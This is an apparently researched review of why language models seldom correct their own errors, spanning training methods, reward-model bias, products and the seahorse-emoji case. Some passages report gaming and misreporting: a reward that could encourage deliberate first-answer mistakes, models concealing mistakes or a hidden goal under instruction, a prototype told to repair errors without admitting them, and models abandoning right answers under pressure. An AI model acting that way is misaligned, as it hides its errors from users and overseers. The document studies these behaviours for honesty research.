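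Cheng and colleagues also had the models rate their confidence after each proposal and used the ratings to find a direction for confidence in the hidden state. Steering towards high confidence made a backtracking word 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to come next, and steering towards low confidence made it 36 to 42 points more likely. These words therefore depend at least partly on an internal assessment. Steering towards high confidence partway through a run removed about four further proposals and 1,300 tokens with little loss of accuracy, so much of the rechecking was unnecessary.

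Some of the signals that precede a correction seem to exist before reasoning training. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) took a direction from a base model's hidden states and used it to trigger backtracking in the reasoning model trained from that base model. The direction didn't correspond to words like "Wait", so it probably represents something more abstract than those words. Kumaran and colleagues, who found an error signal in Gemma, suggest that reasoning models may have learned to act on this kind of signal. If so, reasoning training makes models use a previously unused signal, but it also makes them recheck many answers that they never change.

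## How training makes corrections rare or common

If reasoning training makes models act on error signals they already had, ordinary assistant training may leave those signals unused. The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar argument on LessWrong, based on what a model learns to imitate. The argument doesn't assume that anyone wanted fewer corrections.

### The ideal expert

In pre-training, a model reads text that people wrote, which often contains facts the model doesn't know. In nostalgebraist's example, a physics professor at Princeton describes NPsM, a method nostalgebraist made up, as the gold standard in a field. A reader who trusts the professor can still conclude that NPsM works well and that rival methods are probably worse. A model that draws such conclusions predicts the rest of the document better, so it learns to treat earlier text as evidence about the world.

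This habit causes trouble when the model itself is writing. If its reply contains a fact it never learned, it must have made it up. Yet it still treats the made-up fact as evidence and builds on it, much as the model in Razied's chess example continues as though the queen were gone.

Assistant training then strengthens the habit by teaching the model to write like an expert on whatever the user asks about. The more reliable the supposed author, the more reason there is to treat the text already in the reply as correct. An ideal expert would also have known the answer the first time, and so would rarely write "whoops, I was wrong" or admit to being confused.

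The argument is that a model is worse at detecting errors when it treats its own text as reliable, and less likely to mention the errors it does detect when it imitates an expert. The second effect is closer to an ability being held back. But Yang and Jia's probe classified most wrong answers as correct, which suggests that the first effect matters more, at least for factual questions.

Nostalgebraist also explains why it is hard to train a model to admit ignorance. A person writing an expert answer for the model to learn from only needs to know the truth. The model learns from that answer to state what it knows if it knows the truth too, and to bluff if it doesn't. To write "I don't know" in the right places, the person also has to know what the model knows, which is harder to find out. Nostalgebraist suggests training an expert first, then training it to be more cautious wherever its own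 answers were false or varied between attempts. Examples of correction are similarly hard to write, because they should contain mistakes that this particular model would make.

### Base models and reasoning models

If assistant training were the main reason corrections are rare, base models should correct themselves more often than assistants do. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found signs of self-reflection in only 0.6% of the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to competition maths problems. The paper didn't test an ordinary assistant trained from the same base model. Assistant training might lower the rate, but in this model it could do so by no more than 0.6 percentage points. That fits the simpler explanation that published text contains few corrections.

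Reasoning models are harder for the argument to explain. Their final answers are also supposed to be expert answers, yet the models often correct themselves, and they had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Nostalgebraist's argument allows for this, because it applies only when post-training gives no clear signal against the habit, and a reward for correct final answers may be such a signal. The reasoning is also like a draft, and even an expert's drafts contain false starts. The argument therefore explains the visible answer much better than the reasoning before it.

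### How raters score doubt

Training can discourage corrections through example answers, since the ordinary instruction datasets that Tsui examined contain few correction markers. It can also discourage them through ratings. Developers usually collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people choosing dislike expressions of doubt, the assistant can learn to avoid them.

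*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for words that express certainty or doubt. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements expressing certainty 0.82, and statements expressing doubt a lower score still. Human raters were biased against expressions of doubt, but they didn't favour expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the texts they rejected than in the ones they chose. Models trained on human preferences used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base models and models trained only on example answers used more expressions of doubt.

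Other tests found similar biases. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached different confidence scores to identical answers, and reward models scored the more confident version higher whether the answer was good or bad. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that a reward model should rank plain right answers first, followed by hedged right, hedged wrong and plain wrong ones. Every reward model in that study scored plain wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. The researchers reduced the bias with a correction to the reward model.

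These studies measured hedging, not retraction. An answer that says "no, that should be 2" ends with a definite claim, so raters might like it better than one that stays unsure. None of the studies measured how raters respond to retractions. Researchers could do so by having raters score three answers: one that makes an error and retracts it, one that reaches the same conclusion without the error, and one that leaves the error in place. Raters would have good reason to prefer the clean answer to the retraction, because it is shorter and easier to follow. It would be more worrying if they preferred the uncorrected error, which could easily happen when they can't check the facts and would learn of the mistake only from the retraction.

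Users don't seem to dislike corrections once they know about a mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), people whose chatbot corrected its own misinformation described it as more honest, and one said the correction "reinforced my trust in him". In the comparison groups, which involved a web page or an expert instead, people described lasting damage to their trust. But people rating a single answer may not notice a mistake. The review *Why we believe chatbots* concludes that people's trust follows the polish of a reply more than its accuracy. Both findings could be true, in which case people value corrections but often reward models for replies that hide mistakes.

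### Rewarding a better second answer

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to recover from errors, but only if the reward makes recovery worthwhile. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily such training can fail. The Google DeepMind team had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve 500 competition maths problems, then asked it to correct any error in its solution, without saying whether there was one.

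They first tried training on examples. They collected the model's own two-step attempts, kept those in which a wrong answer became right, and trained the model to imitate them, a method called STaR. They also made artificial examples by pairing wrong answers with right ones. They compared both with their own method, SCoRe:

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Correction rate | Cave rate |
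|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR, successful corrections only | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

(The last two columns convert the paper's figures, which are shares of all problems, into shares of the wrong and right first answers.)

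The model trained with STaR learned only from examples in which changing the answer was correct, and it kept changing right answers. When Kumar and colleagues added examples of right answers left unchanged to the paired data, the resulting model changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The paired training also used a fixed set of answers from the original model. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's answers but worse at correcting those it now produced itself.

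Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes this mismatch because the model trains on its own current answers, but it has another problem. A model can get a high reward for its second answer either by correcting its first one or by getting the first one right and repeating it. Both strategies score equally well on the training problems. The training was meant to teach self-correction, but the model learned the second strategy, a result Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse.

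SCoRe avoids the collapse by training in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It therefore can't succeed just by improving its first answer and has to learn to change it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. The model gains α for correcting a wrong answer, loses α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and gets no bonus when both answers are right or both are wrong. Without the first stage, the gain from the first answer to the second fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6.

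The bonus could encourage the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the original model, two right answers earn a total of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, which is more if α is above 1. There is no sign of deliberate mistakes in the maths results, where first answers improved too, but rewarding correction without also rewarding mistakes is hard.

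In the paper's main result, SCoRe improved self-correction on maths by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The original model corrected 23 of the 500 answers and turned 79 from right to wrong, while the SCoRe model corrected 29 and turned only 7 wrong. On programming problems, where the team trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, corrections accounted for more of the improvement. The share of all problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share that went from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

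SCoRe also did well in a comparison with equal computation. With 32 solutions per maths problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 first attempts and then 16 corrections of them raised it by 10.5 points.

### Rewarding only the final answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simpler reward, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained R1-Zero from a base model without showing it any example solutions. R1-Zero wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right and in the required format.

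For each question, the model made 16 attempts. The training compared each attempt's reward r with the others through

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

and made attempts with a positive A more likely. Counting only correctness, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each of those gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A solution that goes wrong and recovers gets the same score as one that was right throughout, and a solution that never recovers is penalised. The model can therefore learn to recover without anyone showing it how. Nothing in this reward discourages unnecessary checking, though, which may help explain why the reasoning models studied by Cheng and colleagues rechecked so many answers they never changed.

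R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning grew longer, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often when reconsidering a step. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and said the model had developed reflection by itself.

A reward of this kind doesn't show which step was wrong, and if all 16 attempts fail, it provides no information. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) addresses this by training agents on their own explanations of what happened in an attempt, which can be useful even when every attempt failed.

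### New ability or more frequent use

Later work found signs of reflection in models that had never had reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek's account suggests that such training created the ability. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tested 40 versions of the open model OLMo-2, saved at different points during pre-training. The researchers gave each version wrong reasoning followed by "Wait," and checked whether it still reached the right answer. The models succeeded at least once in 231 of 240 combinations of model version and task when the errors were planted, and in 154 when the errors were their own.

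One success is a low standard, since the sets of the models' own errors contained between 41 and 988 questions. The questions were also hard, because the researchers kept only those that every version of a given size had got wrong. With more pre-training, the models became much more likely to point out their own errors, but they improved less consistently at fixing them. As in Tsui's tests with "Wait", every item contained an error, so the results don't show how often the models would have objected to correct reasoning.

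Zhu and colleagues gave the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B the reasoning of a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, cut off just before that reasoning model wrote "wait". The base model reflected in 18.6% of cases, up from 0.6%, while the reasoning model did so in nearly all its answers. The base model could reflect, but it may have been continuing a style of writing in which "wait" is common. It also didn't have to find the places where reflection made sense, because the reasoning model's text had already determined them.

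In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to separate the ability to perform a reasoning step from the ability to determine when to perform it. They had a base model write a solution and compared its next token with the one a reasoning model would have produced. Where the two differed, they identified the kind of step the reasoning model was performing, such as checking a result or backtracking, and steered the base model towards it.

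Steering base models closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between them and reasoning models trained purely with reinforcement learning. In the best case on grade-school maths, it raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's accuracy from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. These gains came from steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens, and steering in random directions gave worse results than no steering. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mainly to teach a model when to use steps it can already perform.

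This only partly supports the idea of a latent ability. The reasoning model supplied the timing, and in self-correction, knowing when to backtrack is largely the same as noticing an error. So the base models may already have known how to go back and try again, with training teaching them when to do it. The study also measured accuracy on maths problems rather than corrections, so backtracking may account for only part of the gain.

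However, steering closed only 11% of the gap for models trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation teaches new kinds of reasoning step, though they acknowledge that their steering may have worked less well on these models. Tsui's fine-tuning on reasoning traces was also a form of distillation, which is another reason to doubt that it only brought out an existing ability.

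*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) presents evidence against the idea that models only need prompting to use their self-correction ability. In its experiments, other models argued against answers from Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. When the original answer was right and the challenger was wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma 25.1%. When the original answer was wrong and the challenger was right, they ended on the right answer 84.1% and 93.2% of the time. Both models often gave in, whether or not the challenger was right. Training them to answer more accurately, including with SCoRe, did little to change how often they gave up right answers.

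Abbasloo and Cheng then trained each model to answer a question, argue against its answer, judge that argument and answer again. The reward penalised abandoning a right answer and rejecting a valid challenge equally, so a model couldn't do well just by rejecting every challenge. The share of right answers the models abandoned was, on average, 25.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary training for Qwen and 36.1 points lower for Gemma. The improvement carried over to challengers the models hadn't faced in training.

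The paper describes this capability as "trained rather than elicited" because asking the model to reflect, or taking many answers and voting, didn't produce the same improvement. But training can also strengthen an ability that prompts fail to bring out, and the experiments can't easily distinguish this from creating one. Judging someone else's argument is also a different task from noticing an error unprompted. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) studied a task closer to noticing, in which models were trained only to judge whether their own answers were right. The models also became better at solving the problems. Training can therefore improve at least part of the skill of noticing errors.

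### Why planted mistakes teach so little

An approach that would take less compute is to plant errors in correct solutions and train a model to fix them. Engineers similarly train self-driving cars to steer back after artificial disturbances. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

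A fifth of the training solutions contained between one and four inserted errors. Each wrong step was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. The models learned to predict those words and the right step but not the wrong step, so the training didn't directly teach them to make mistakes.

The models learned to correct planted errors but mostly failed on natural ones, which came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen recognised 78% of natural errors on multiplication but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake. Overall accuracy rose by less than five percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points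 for two models and not at all for the third.

The method failed even though the planted errors included most of the natural ones. When the researchers generated 10,000 planted errors for each natural multiplication error, the exact natural error appeared at least once in 95% to 99% of cases. The method also failed on Sudoku, where moves are easy to check, so the difficulty of checking doesn't explain the failure. Wu and colleagues conclude that context matters, because a model makes a particular mistake in a particular place and random errors don't reproduce that match. A likely reason is that the model usually assigns a planted error a low probability at that point, so it can learn to flag improbable steps. Its own errors lack that cue because they are steps to which it assigned a high probability.

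This doesn't necessarily conflict with Tsui's result, in which fine-tuning on reasoning traces removed most of a model's blind spot. The blind spot rate measures performance on planted errors, which the models in this experiment also learned to catch. The results would conflict only if Tsui's model had also become much better at catching its own mistakes, which the blind spot rate doesn't measure.

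The training examples also differed. In a reasoning trace, a model works through its own difficulties, tries other methods and checks the results. In an example with an injected error, only a stock phrase and the right step follow the error, which teaches a model what a correction looks like but not how to find an error. AE Studio's fine-tuning on invented restarts similarly produced more restarts but did not increase the share that helped.

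### Training models to admit mistakes

A model can also be trained to report what was wrong with its answer without changing it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answered, a system message prompted it to list the instructions it should have followed and say whether it had. A separate reward model scored this confession only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a fault.

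In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those with no violation, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an account of the same research, breaks down the results of tests for hallucination, where a model makes up facts. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, falsely confessed in 11%, and correctly reported no hallucination in 42.2%. These figures add up to only 95.3%, so rates based on them are approximate, but they imply that the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed for about 21% of answers that contained none.

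The model admitted far more mistakes when it was rewarded separately for admitting them, but it also raised many false alarms. OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confession training can make a model report the mistakes it notices, but there is little sign that it helps the model notice more of them, and it doesn't correct the answer.

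In the SPAR research programme in spring 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li compared sources of mistakes for this kind of training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short conversations in which the assistant gave a right or wrong answer, the user asked whether it had lied, and the assistant told the truth. The wrong answers were mistakes GPT-4.1 sometimes made in one version and answers it never gave in another.

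The researchers then tested the models on new factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. The model trained on planted mistakes got 48% wrong, while the one trained on its own mistakes got 11% wrong. The write-up gives the original model's error rate as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another, so the second model may have lost little or no accuracy. Unlike the injection experiment, this method trained the model to produce the wrong answers as well as the admissions. The researchers say the method doesn't work without training on the wrong answers.

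However, training on planted mistakes produced honesty that carried over better to other situations. The researchers used a system prompt that told the models to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, then measured how much more often each model admitted a mistake when its answer was wrong than when it was right. The gap was 48 percentage points after training on planted mistakes and only 5 after training on the model's own mistakes, about the same as with no training. The model trained on planted mistakes was also much more likely to reveal a hidden goal the researchers had given it.

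Chaurasia and colleagues compared mistakes that the model made often with ones it made rarely, and found almost no difference. This counts against the obvious explanation, which is that training a model to disown its own mistakes doesn't teach honesty because the model believes them. They have no firm explanation of their own, and the results cover one model with little repetition. The results are also compatible with the finding that planted errors fail to teach self-correction. A model with a hidden goal has the goal in its instructions and only has to admit it, while a model correcting its own answer first has to notice that something is wrong.

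### Side effect or decision

Much of this evidence suggests that rare corrections are a side effect of training. The correction rate was already very low in the base model that Zhu and colleagues tested. Raters and reward models penalised doubt even when the more confident answer was wrong, which no developer would want. SCoRe is the clearest case, because its developers were trying to increase corrections and ordinary reinforcement learning still taught the model not to make them. OpenAI likewise says that combining many goals in one reward can "accidentally nudge the model toward behaviors we don't want".

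Developers do make some decisions that affect corrections, though. When DeepSeek turned R1-Zero into the finished R1, it added a helpfulness reward that scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. This let the model keep its false starts in the reasoning while the reward favoured a useful final answer. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, because people found this easier to read, even though tests showed that it slightly reduced performance. That decision concerned mixed languages, not corrections, but a deliberate decision to suppress corrections could be documented in the same way.

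Some researchers have trained models to make visible corrections. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a grader flagged a possible error in one model's text, and another model continued the text to address it. A judge then checked that the continuation read as if the original author had noticed the mistake, with no mention of a grader. The result looks like self-correction, although the grader found the error.

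Researchers have published evidence of the bias against doubt since at least 2024, so developers who still train on such ratings can foresee the effect and are partly choosing to leave it in place. But the failures of paired examples and injected errors show that adding corrections to the training data isn't enough to produce useful ones.

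## How products handle corrections within an answer

Training affects how readily a model corrects itself, but the product determines whether it can do so before anyone sees the mistake. The model can make any number of false starts before a sentence reaches the user's screen, using only time and computation, but after that it can only add a retraction.

### One request from start to finish

Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* uses the question "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?" The usual method is to divide repeatedly and keep the remainders. 1071 is twice 462 plus 147, 462 is three times 147 plus 21, and 147 is seven times 21, so the answer is 21. If the model mistakenly writes 157 instead of 147 in the first step and continues without noticing, the same method gives an answer of 1.

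Whether a model catches a mistake in its answer depends partly on settings chosen before it starts writing. A developer picks a model and often an effort level, which controls how much work the model does. OpenAI lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort affects how long Claude thinks and "how much it verifies". At higher levels, Claude runs more tests and double-checks more before replying.

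If reasoning is on, the model works through the problem in a separate block of text before starting the answer. Anthropic describes Claude checking intermediate results there and abandoning approaches that fail. If the model writes 157 in this block and then corrects it to 21, the user sees only the 21. The answer then streams, meaning that each piece of text appears on the screen as the model produces it. If the model first makes the mistake in the answer, the user may read it before the model has written enough to detect it.

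The same guide warns that a model with reasoning off "has to get everything right on the first try". This is a little too strong, because the model can still retract a mistake in the visible answer. But the warning shows that Anthropic expects the model to check its work before the answer begins.

Turning reasoning on also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude decides for each request whether to think and how much. It may skip thinking on a question that looks simple, and if the question is harder than it looks, the error appears in the answer uncorrected.

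How hard it is to repair an error depends on where the error has gone:

| Where the error is | Who or what has received it | What a repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Nobody outside the system | More reasoning |
| Text on a screen | The reader | A visible retraction, or an interface that replaces the text |
| Speech | The listener | A spoken retraction |
| Data for another program | The program | A complete new output, if the program accepts one |
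| An instruction to a tool | The tool, which may already have acted | Another action that reverses the first, if one exists |

Mistakes matter most when the model uses tools, because some actions can't be undone. Claude can think between tool calls, so it can notice from a result that its last step was wrong and choose a better next step. That is enough to recover from a bad database search, but it can't take back a sent email. Some developers also force the model to use a tool. On Claude models that support this, the response starts with the tool call and contains no thinking block, so the model acts without any written check. Several of the newest Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, don't support forced tool use with thinking on and don't let developers turn thinking off, so developers can't force them to use a tool.

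OpenAI's guide says that some of its models can also write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning. For applications where speed matters, it suggests asking for a short preamble so that the user sees something sooner. If later reasoning contradicts a claim in that preamble, the model has to correct it in text the user can see.

### Why companies hide the reasoning

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it explained why it had decided to hide the model's raw reasoning. It said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Chain of thought monitoring means reading a model's reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI also did not want to show users an "unaligned chain of thought",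 meaning reasoning it had not trained to follow its content rules.

Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on its reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision because he wants to see how the models he builds on reach their answers.

None of these reasons is about corrections, which OpenAI hid along with the rest of the reasoning. Users couldn't see the corrections but still got the benefit in the final answer. "User experience" might include a wish to spare people the false starts, but the phrase is too vague to establish that.

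Anthropic similarly restricts access to Claude's reasoning. Its developer interface never returns the raw reasoning, only a summary written by a different model, and recent models omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it. The company says summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse", and that omitting them lets the answer start streaming sooner. On several models, asking Claude to write out its internal reasoning in the answer may lead to a refusal.

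Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but a good summary might still leave out an error such as 157 and its correction. A reader who finds no corrections in a summary therefore can't conclude that the model made none.

These product decisions are deliberate and well documented. They reduce how often users see a model acknowledge its mistakes, but not how often the model corrects them.

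### Delay and who gets reasoning

Delay is the best-documented reason to limit checking. OpenAI describes the "none" setting as suitable for tasks where speed is critical and reasoning brings no benefit, and lists voice as a common use. Its guide recommends "xhigh", the second-highest level, only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit that justifies the extra delay and cost.

Reasoning before answering can cause long waits. According to OpenAI's guide, a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for a single response, depending on the problem's complexity. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, 3,000 reasoning tokens would delay the answer by 30 seconds, and 30,000 would delay it by five minutes. A person might accept such delays for a difficult proof, but probably not in a spoken conversation.

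A voice assistant is therefore a plausible case of a product that suppresses self-correction. When the developer turns reasoning off to avoid silence, the model can't check its answer before the listener hears it. But OpenAI describes the setting as being for tasks that don't benefit from reasoning, so it doesn't present it as reducing accuracy. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 was more direct about the trade-off, telling developers that lower effort meant "accepting some reduction in capability". According to Anthropic, Claude's default at the time was maximum effort, so customers got the reduction only if they chose a lower setting.

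In consumer products, the default seems to matter a great deal. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to select one. GPT-5 then introduced a router, which sends some questions to a reasoning model automatically. As Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, revealed how few people had been using reasoning before. Willison (2025) quotes the figures, which give the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day:

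| ChatGPT users | Before GPT-5 | Just after its release |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus (the $20-a-month plan) | 7% | 24% |

The share of free users getting any reasoning rose at least sevenfold within days. The router was probably not the only cause. The launch attracted a lot of attention, and Altman gave the figures while explaining why OpenAI was raising its limits on reasoning use.

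These numbers can support either side of the argument over whether product decisions hold self-correction back. Even after the change, 93% of free users went a day without an answer from a reasoning model. Since switching reasoning on greatly raised the Qwen3 models' repair rates in Tsui's tests, many of the answers those users got probably contained mistakes that reasoning would have caught. On the other hand, paying users could already choose reasoning before the change, and most didn't. OpenAI then made reasoning easier to get.

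### How long cost can explain the limit

OpenAI and Anthropic charge developers for hidden reasoning at the same rate as visible text. For a 300-token answer, adding 3,000 tokens of reasoning makes the model write 11 times as much, and adding 30,000 makes it write 101 times as much. The price rises by the same factor, ignoring the charge for reading the question.

AI is getting cheaper very quickly, though. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in September that the price of a given level of performance is falling 13-fold a year. If an answer with reasoning costs m times as much as one without, the time until it costs what the plain answer costs today is

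t = ln(m) / ln(13) years

The wait is about 11 months for m = 11 and about 22 months for m = 101. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower rate of 5- to 10-fold a year. At 5-fold a year, the waits would be about 18 and 34 months.

So a company that couldn't afford to add moderate reasoning to a product in late 2025 could probably afford it by late 2026 or early 2027, with the same model quality and budget. If a limit lasts much longer than that, cost alone doesn't explain it well.

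In practice, companies don't keep everything else the same. *The Price of Progress* also finds that advances in performance have relied on models that cost more to run. A company can spend its savings on a larger model, more users or longer reasoning. Reasoning also remains 11 times as expensive as no reasoning, however cheap both become, so leaving it out always saves some money.

The supply of chips is another limit, and a falling price doesn't immediately remove it. When Altman raised the limits on reasoning in August 2025, he said OpenAI would have to make "capacity tradeoffs". Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) quotes his examples, which include tradeoffs between ChatGPT and the developer interface and between research and products. This is direct evidence that the checking a user gets competes for capacity with a company's other plans.

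Short visible corrections add little to the cost of an answer, so cost is a poor explanation for their absence. A retraction such as "no, that should be 147" takes about ten tokens, or 3% of a 300-token answer. The main expense is checking every answer for errors, including the many that have none.

### Readability and predictable output

Visible corrections make answers longer and harder to follow. Someone skimming for a greatest common divisor, for example, may copy a wrong number before reaching the right one. Product teams probably consider this, but the closest OpenAI's explanation comes to mentioning readability is a general remark about user experience. The idea that corrections are limited for readability is therefore mostly an inference.

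One research prototype does instruct a model not to name a mistake. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), a small model writes the first words of a reply so that they can appear immediately, and a second model continues from them. The opening is sometimes wrong, and it can't be removed once it has appeared. One set of instructions for the second model includes the lines "Do NOT explain the mistake. Just pivot." The model is supposed to write a short bridging sentence and then give the right answer, avoiding words such as "wrong" and "incorrect".

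Another version goes further and tells the model to treat an absurd opening as a joke, using a playful tone "as if the detour was intentional". A user would get the right answer but might never learn that the reply started with an error.

The prototype's designers wanted instant, natural-sounding replies, and they told the model to repair its errors without admitting them. They restricted only how the model worded its repairs. A product that deliberately suppressed explicit correction would work this way, but the prototype is only a research design and doesn't show that any large company gives its assistant similar instructions.

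Software that reads a model's output often needs an exact format, so a correction a person could follow can make the output unusable. Suppose a shop's program needs orders in JSON, a standard data format, and the model writes a quantity of 3 when the customer asked for 2. If the model then adds "sorry, that should be 2", the program will probably reject the whole output, because the apology isn't valid JSON. The developer therefore has good reason to forbid such comments. The model can instead check the order in its reasoning before it answers, or the program can request a new version.

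Reasoning also makes costs harder to predict. Developers can cap the total number of tokens, and hidden reasoning counts towards the cap. OpenAI warns that a model may reach the cap before it writes any visible text, in which case the developer pays for an empty answer. It recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. A tight cap keeps the bill predictable but can stop the model halfway through checking its answer, and Lee's experiments suggest that cutting replies short removes many corrections.

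### The seahorse emoji

When people asked ChatGPT whether a seahorse emoji existed, it often said yes, produced the wrong emoji, corrected itself, and tried again, over and over in the visible answer. Unicode, the standard that defines emojis, has no seahorse. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* traces the first known example to October 2024, but the question became famous in September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release.

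Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* collects several chatbot replies about a seahorse emoji. In one, ChatGPT presented a unicorn as the official seahorse emoji, then wrote "oops, no wait, that's unicorn". In another, GPT-5 announced its "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER", produced the unicorn again and wrote "stop brain". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 offered a unicorn and then a wave, rejecting both. It then apologised for not displaying emojis reliably but still claimed that the seahorse emoji existed.

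Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, published the best-known explanation, and *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) describes it in detail. At each step, a model's last layer compares its hidden state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The closer the match, the more likely the software is to pick that token. To write the word "hello", the model has to build a hidden state close to the vector for "hello".

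Vogel examined a model with the logit lens, a method that applies this last step to the hidden states of earlier layers to see what each would produce. In the later layers, the model had combined "seahorse" with "emoji". Combining "fish" with "emoji" in the same way leads to the fish emoji, but there is no token for a seahorse emoji, so the last step produces a near neighbour, such as a tropical fish or a horse. The model reads the wrong emoji as part of the text at its next step, and only then can it detect that the emoji isn't a seahorse.

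This explains the individual slips well, but not why the model treats the emoji as real. duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes Vogel's suggestions for why. Many people falsely remember a seahorse emoji, and a model may have learned this from their writing. It may also have generalized from the many other sea animals in Unicode. Someone formally proposed a seahorse emoji, but the proposal failed in 2018.

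Spicker seems wrong to argue that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its vocabulary falls short, so that more facts, or a system for looking them up, wouldn't help. The reply usually begins with "Yes", which is a factual error, and if the model's knowledge included the fact that the seahorse emoji doesn't exist, it would have no reason to try to write it. Google's AI Mode, which is part of its search engine, told Tangermann that there was no such emoji. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports plain answers from Gemini and Meta AI as well, both of which had information about the online discussion of the problem.

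The false "Yes" also explains why so many corrections failed. With each "no, wait", ChatGPT correctly rejected the latest emoji but kept the original claim, so it tried again and failed for the same reason. Most of the evidence so far suggests that models struggle more to notice errors than to fix them. Here ChatGPT repeatedly noticed errors but didn't fix them, so its repair rate per attempt in the two-state model was close to zero. Some runs did end well, and heise online reports that ChatGPT eventually found the right answer.

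Tangermann sees the behaviour as an attempt to please the user, but the question doesn't ask for a yes, and a wish to please wouldn't explain why the model picks fish and horses. Know Your Meme credits the blogger Jasper Hajonides van der Meulen with another explanation, that the corrections are a habit learned from training data, where statements followed by corrections are very common. Zhu and colleagues measured a low rate of reflection in a base model, which fits poorly with this explanation, though a correction would be far more likely than usual after a unicorn has been labelled as a seahorse.

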